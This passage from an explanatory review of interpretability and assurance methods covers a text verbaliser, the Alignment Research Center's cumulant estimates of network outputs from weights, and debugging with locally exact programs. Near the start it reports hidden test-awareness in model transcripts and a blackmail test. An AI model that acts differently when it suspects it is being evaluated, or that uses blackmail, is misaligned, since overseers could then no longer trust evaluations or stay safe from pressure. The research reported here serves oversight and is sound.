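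Human assumptions also entered before the main training. Without preparation, the verbaliser produced nonsense, so both models first learned from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. For these summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They admit that this prompt "leads the witness" and that they didn't study the resulting bias carefully. But they argue that the later training rewards only reconstruction, and that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a leading question.

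The method can reveal possible problems but can't rule them out. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, the texts suggested awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those 10 sets, the model never mentioned being tested. On a test of whether the model would use blackmail, however, the texts suggested awareness less often than the model mentioned it, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens per transcript. A verbaliser may also be unable to put some information into words.

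### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center is developing methods that, unlike those described so far, don't end in a label or text that people can read. Its researchers want a computer to use formal rules to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, even if no human could understand why the network behaves that way.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of untrained networks with random weights. They calculate how the distribution of inputs changes as it passes through each layer, rather than running many random inputs through the network and averaging the results, as is usual.

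A single unit shows the idea. Suppose its inputs are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their weighted sum is also normal, with a variance $\sigma^2$ equal to the sum of the squared weights. After ReLU, the unit's average output is exactly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40\,\sigma$$

With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, $\sigma$ is 1 and the average is about 0.40. We don't have to run the unit on any inputs to find this.

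Later layers are harder, because their inputs are correlated and no longer normally distributed. The program therefore tracks *cumulants*, numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The program updates the cumulants at every layer and ignores those above a chosen order.

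For networks with $n$ units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method reduces this to $n/\varepsilon^2$ when the depth is fixed and the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked with ReLU. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

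The advantage of calculating from the weights over random testing grows for rare events, which matter most for assurance. If a network does something on one input in a million, 100,000 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. A calculation from the weights doesn't need an example of the event to estimate its probability. If this worked on a trained language model, we might learn how likely a catastrophic output was without having seen one or knowing what would cause it.

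That is still a distant prospect. The networks have random weights, and the theory is better suited to wide, shallow ones. The theorem bounds only the average error over many random networks, so the error for a particular network could be much larger. Cumulant estimates also ignore whatever an explanation leaves out, instead of allowing for the worst case as compact proofs do, so they give no guarantee.

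Training may also create exactly the structure that the method leaves out. Let $x$ and $y$ be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let $z = xy$, which is a version of XOR. All three variables have mean zero, and each pair has covariance zero. A program that tracked only these first two orders of cumulants would miss that $x$ and $y$ determine $z$. The dependence appears in the third-order cumulant, but each extra order multiplies the computation by roughly the width of the network. If $z$ were the product of ten such inputs, the dependence would first appear at order eleven.

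A defender could answer that a program might learn to find and track the important structure without anyone naming it. The results for random networks don't test this. People would still have to give the method formal definitions of the inputs and of the quantity to estimate. Wu and colleagues give board games, formal mathematics and simulated physics as suitable cases. Defining a catastrophic reply would require an abstract description of the behaviour, but not of the network's steps.

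Low-order cumulants are themselves abstract, since many distributions can share them. But they don't represent anything outside the network, and they don't form an algorithm that a person could read. The method could therefore support prediction and perhaps some assurance while giving people almost no understanding of the particular network.

### Debugging without one complete program

Another proposal keeps algorithmic descriptions but doesn't require a single program for the whole network. An explanation meets its standard if engineers can use it for debugging, which means locating the mechanism behind a failure, changing that mechanism without causing damage elsewhere, and certifying the result for every input in a stated domain. Software engineers already work this way when they prove that one of a web browser's routines handles memory safely, even though they can't prove that the browser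 will never crash.

In this proposal, the basic unit of explanation is a small program that applies only under stated conditions. For a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, one such program applies when $x_1$ is greater than $x_2$ and outputs $x_1 - x_2$. Within a region of inputs where no ReLU unit switches on or off, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which a solver can check for all inputs in the region at once. Several different explanations may be acceptable if each is exact in its domain, so researchers don't need to find one true algorithm.

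The small programs are still algorithmic descriptions, so this standard reduces the need for such descriptions but doesn't eliminate it. People also have to choose the domain and define what counts as a failure. Supporters can reply that these assumptions are easier to test than a label on a feature, because a solver will produce a counterexample if the program is wrong.

The main difficulty is scale. A network with 100 ReLU units has up to $2^{100}$ combinations of active and inactive units, and standard attention is hard for solvers to handle. The proposal may therefore require new architectures as well as new explanations.
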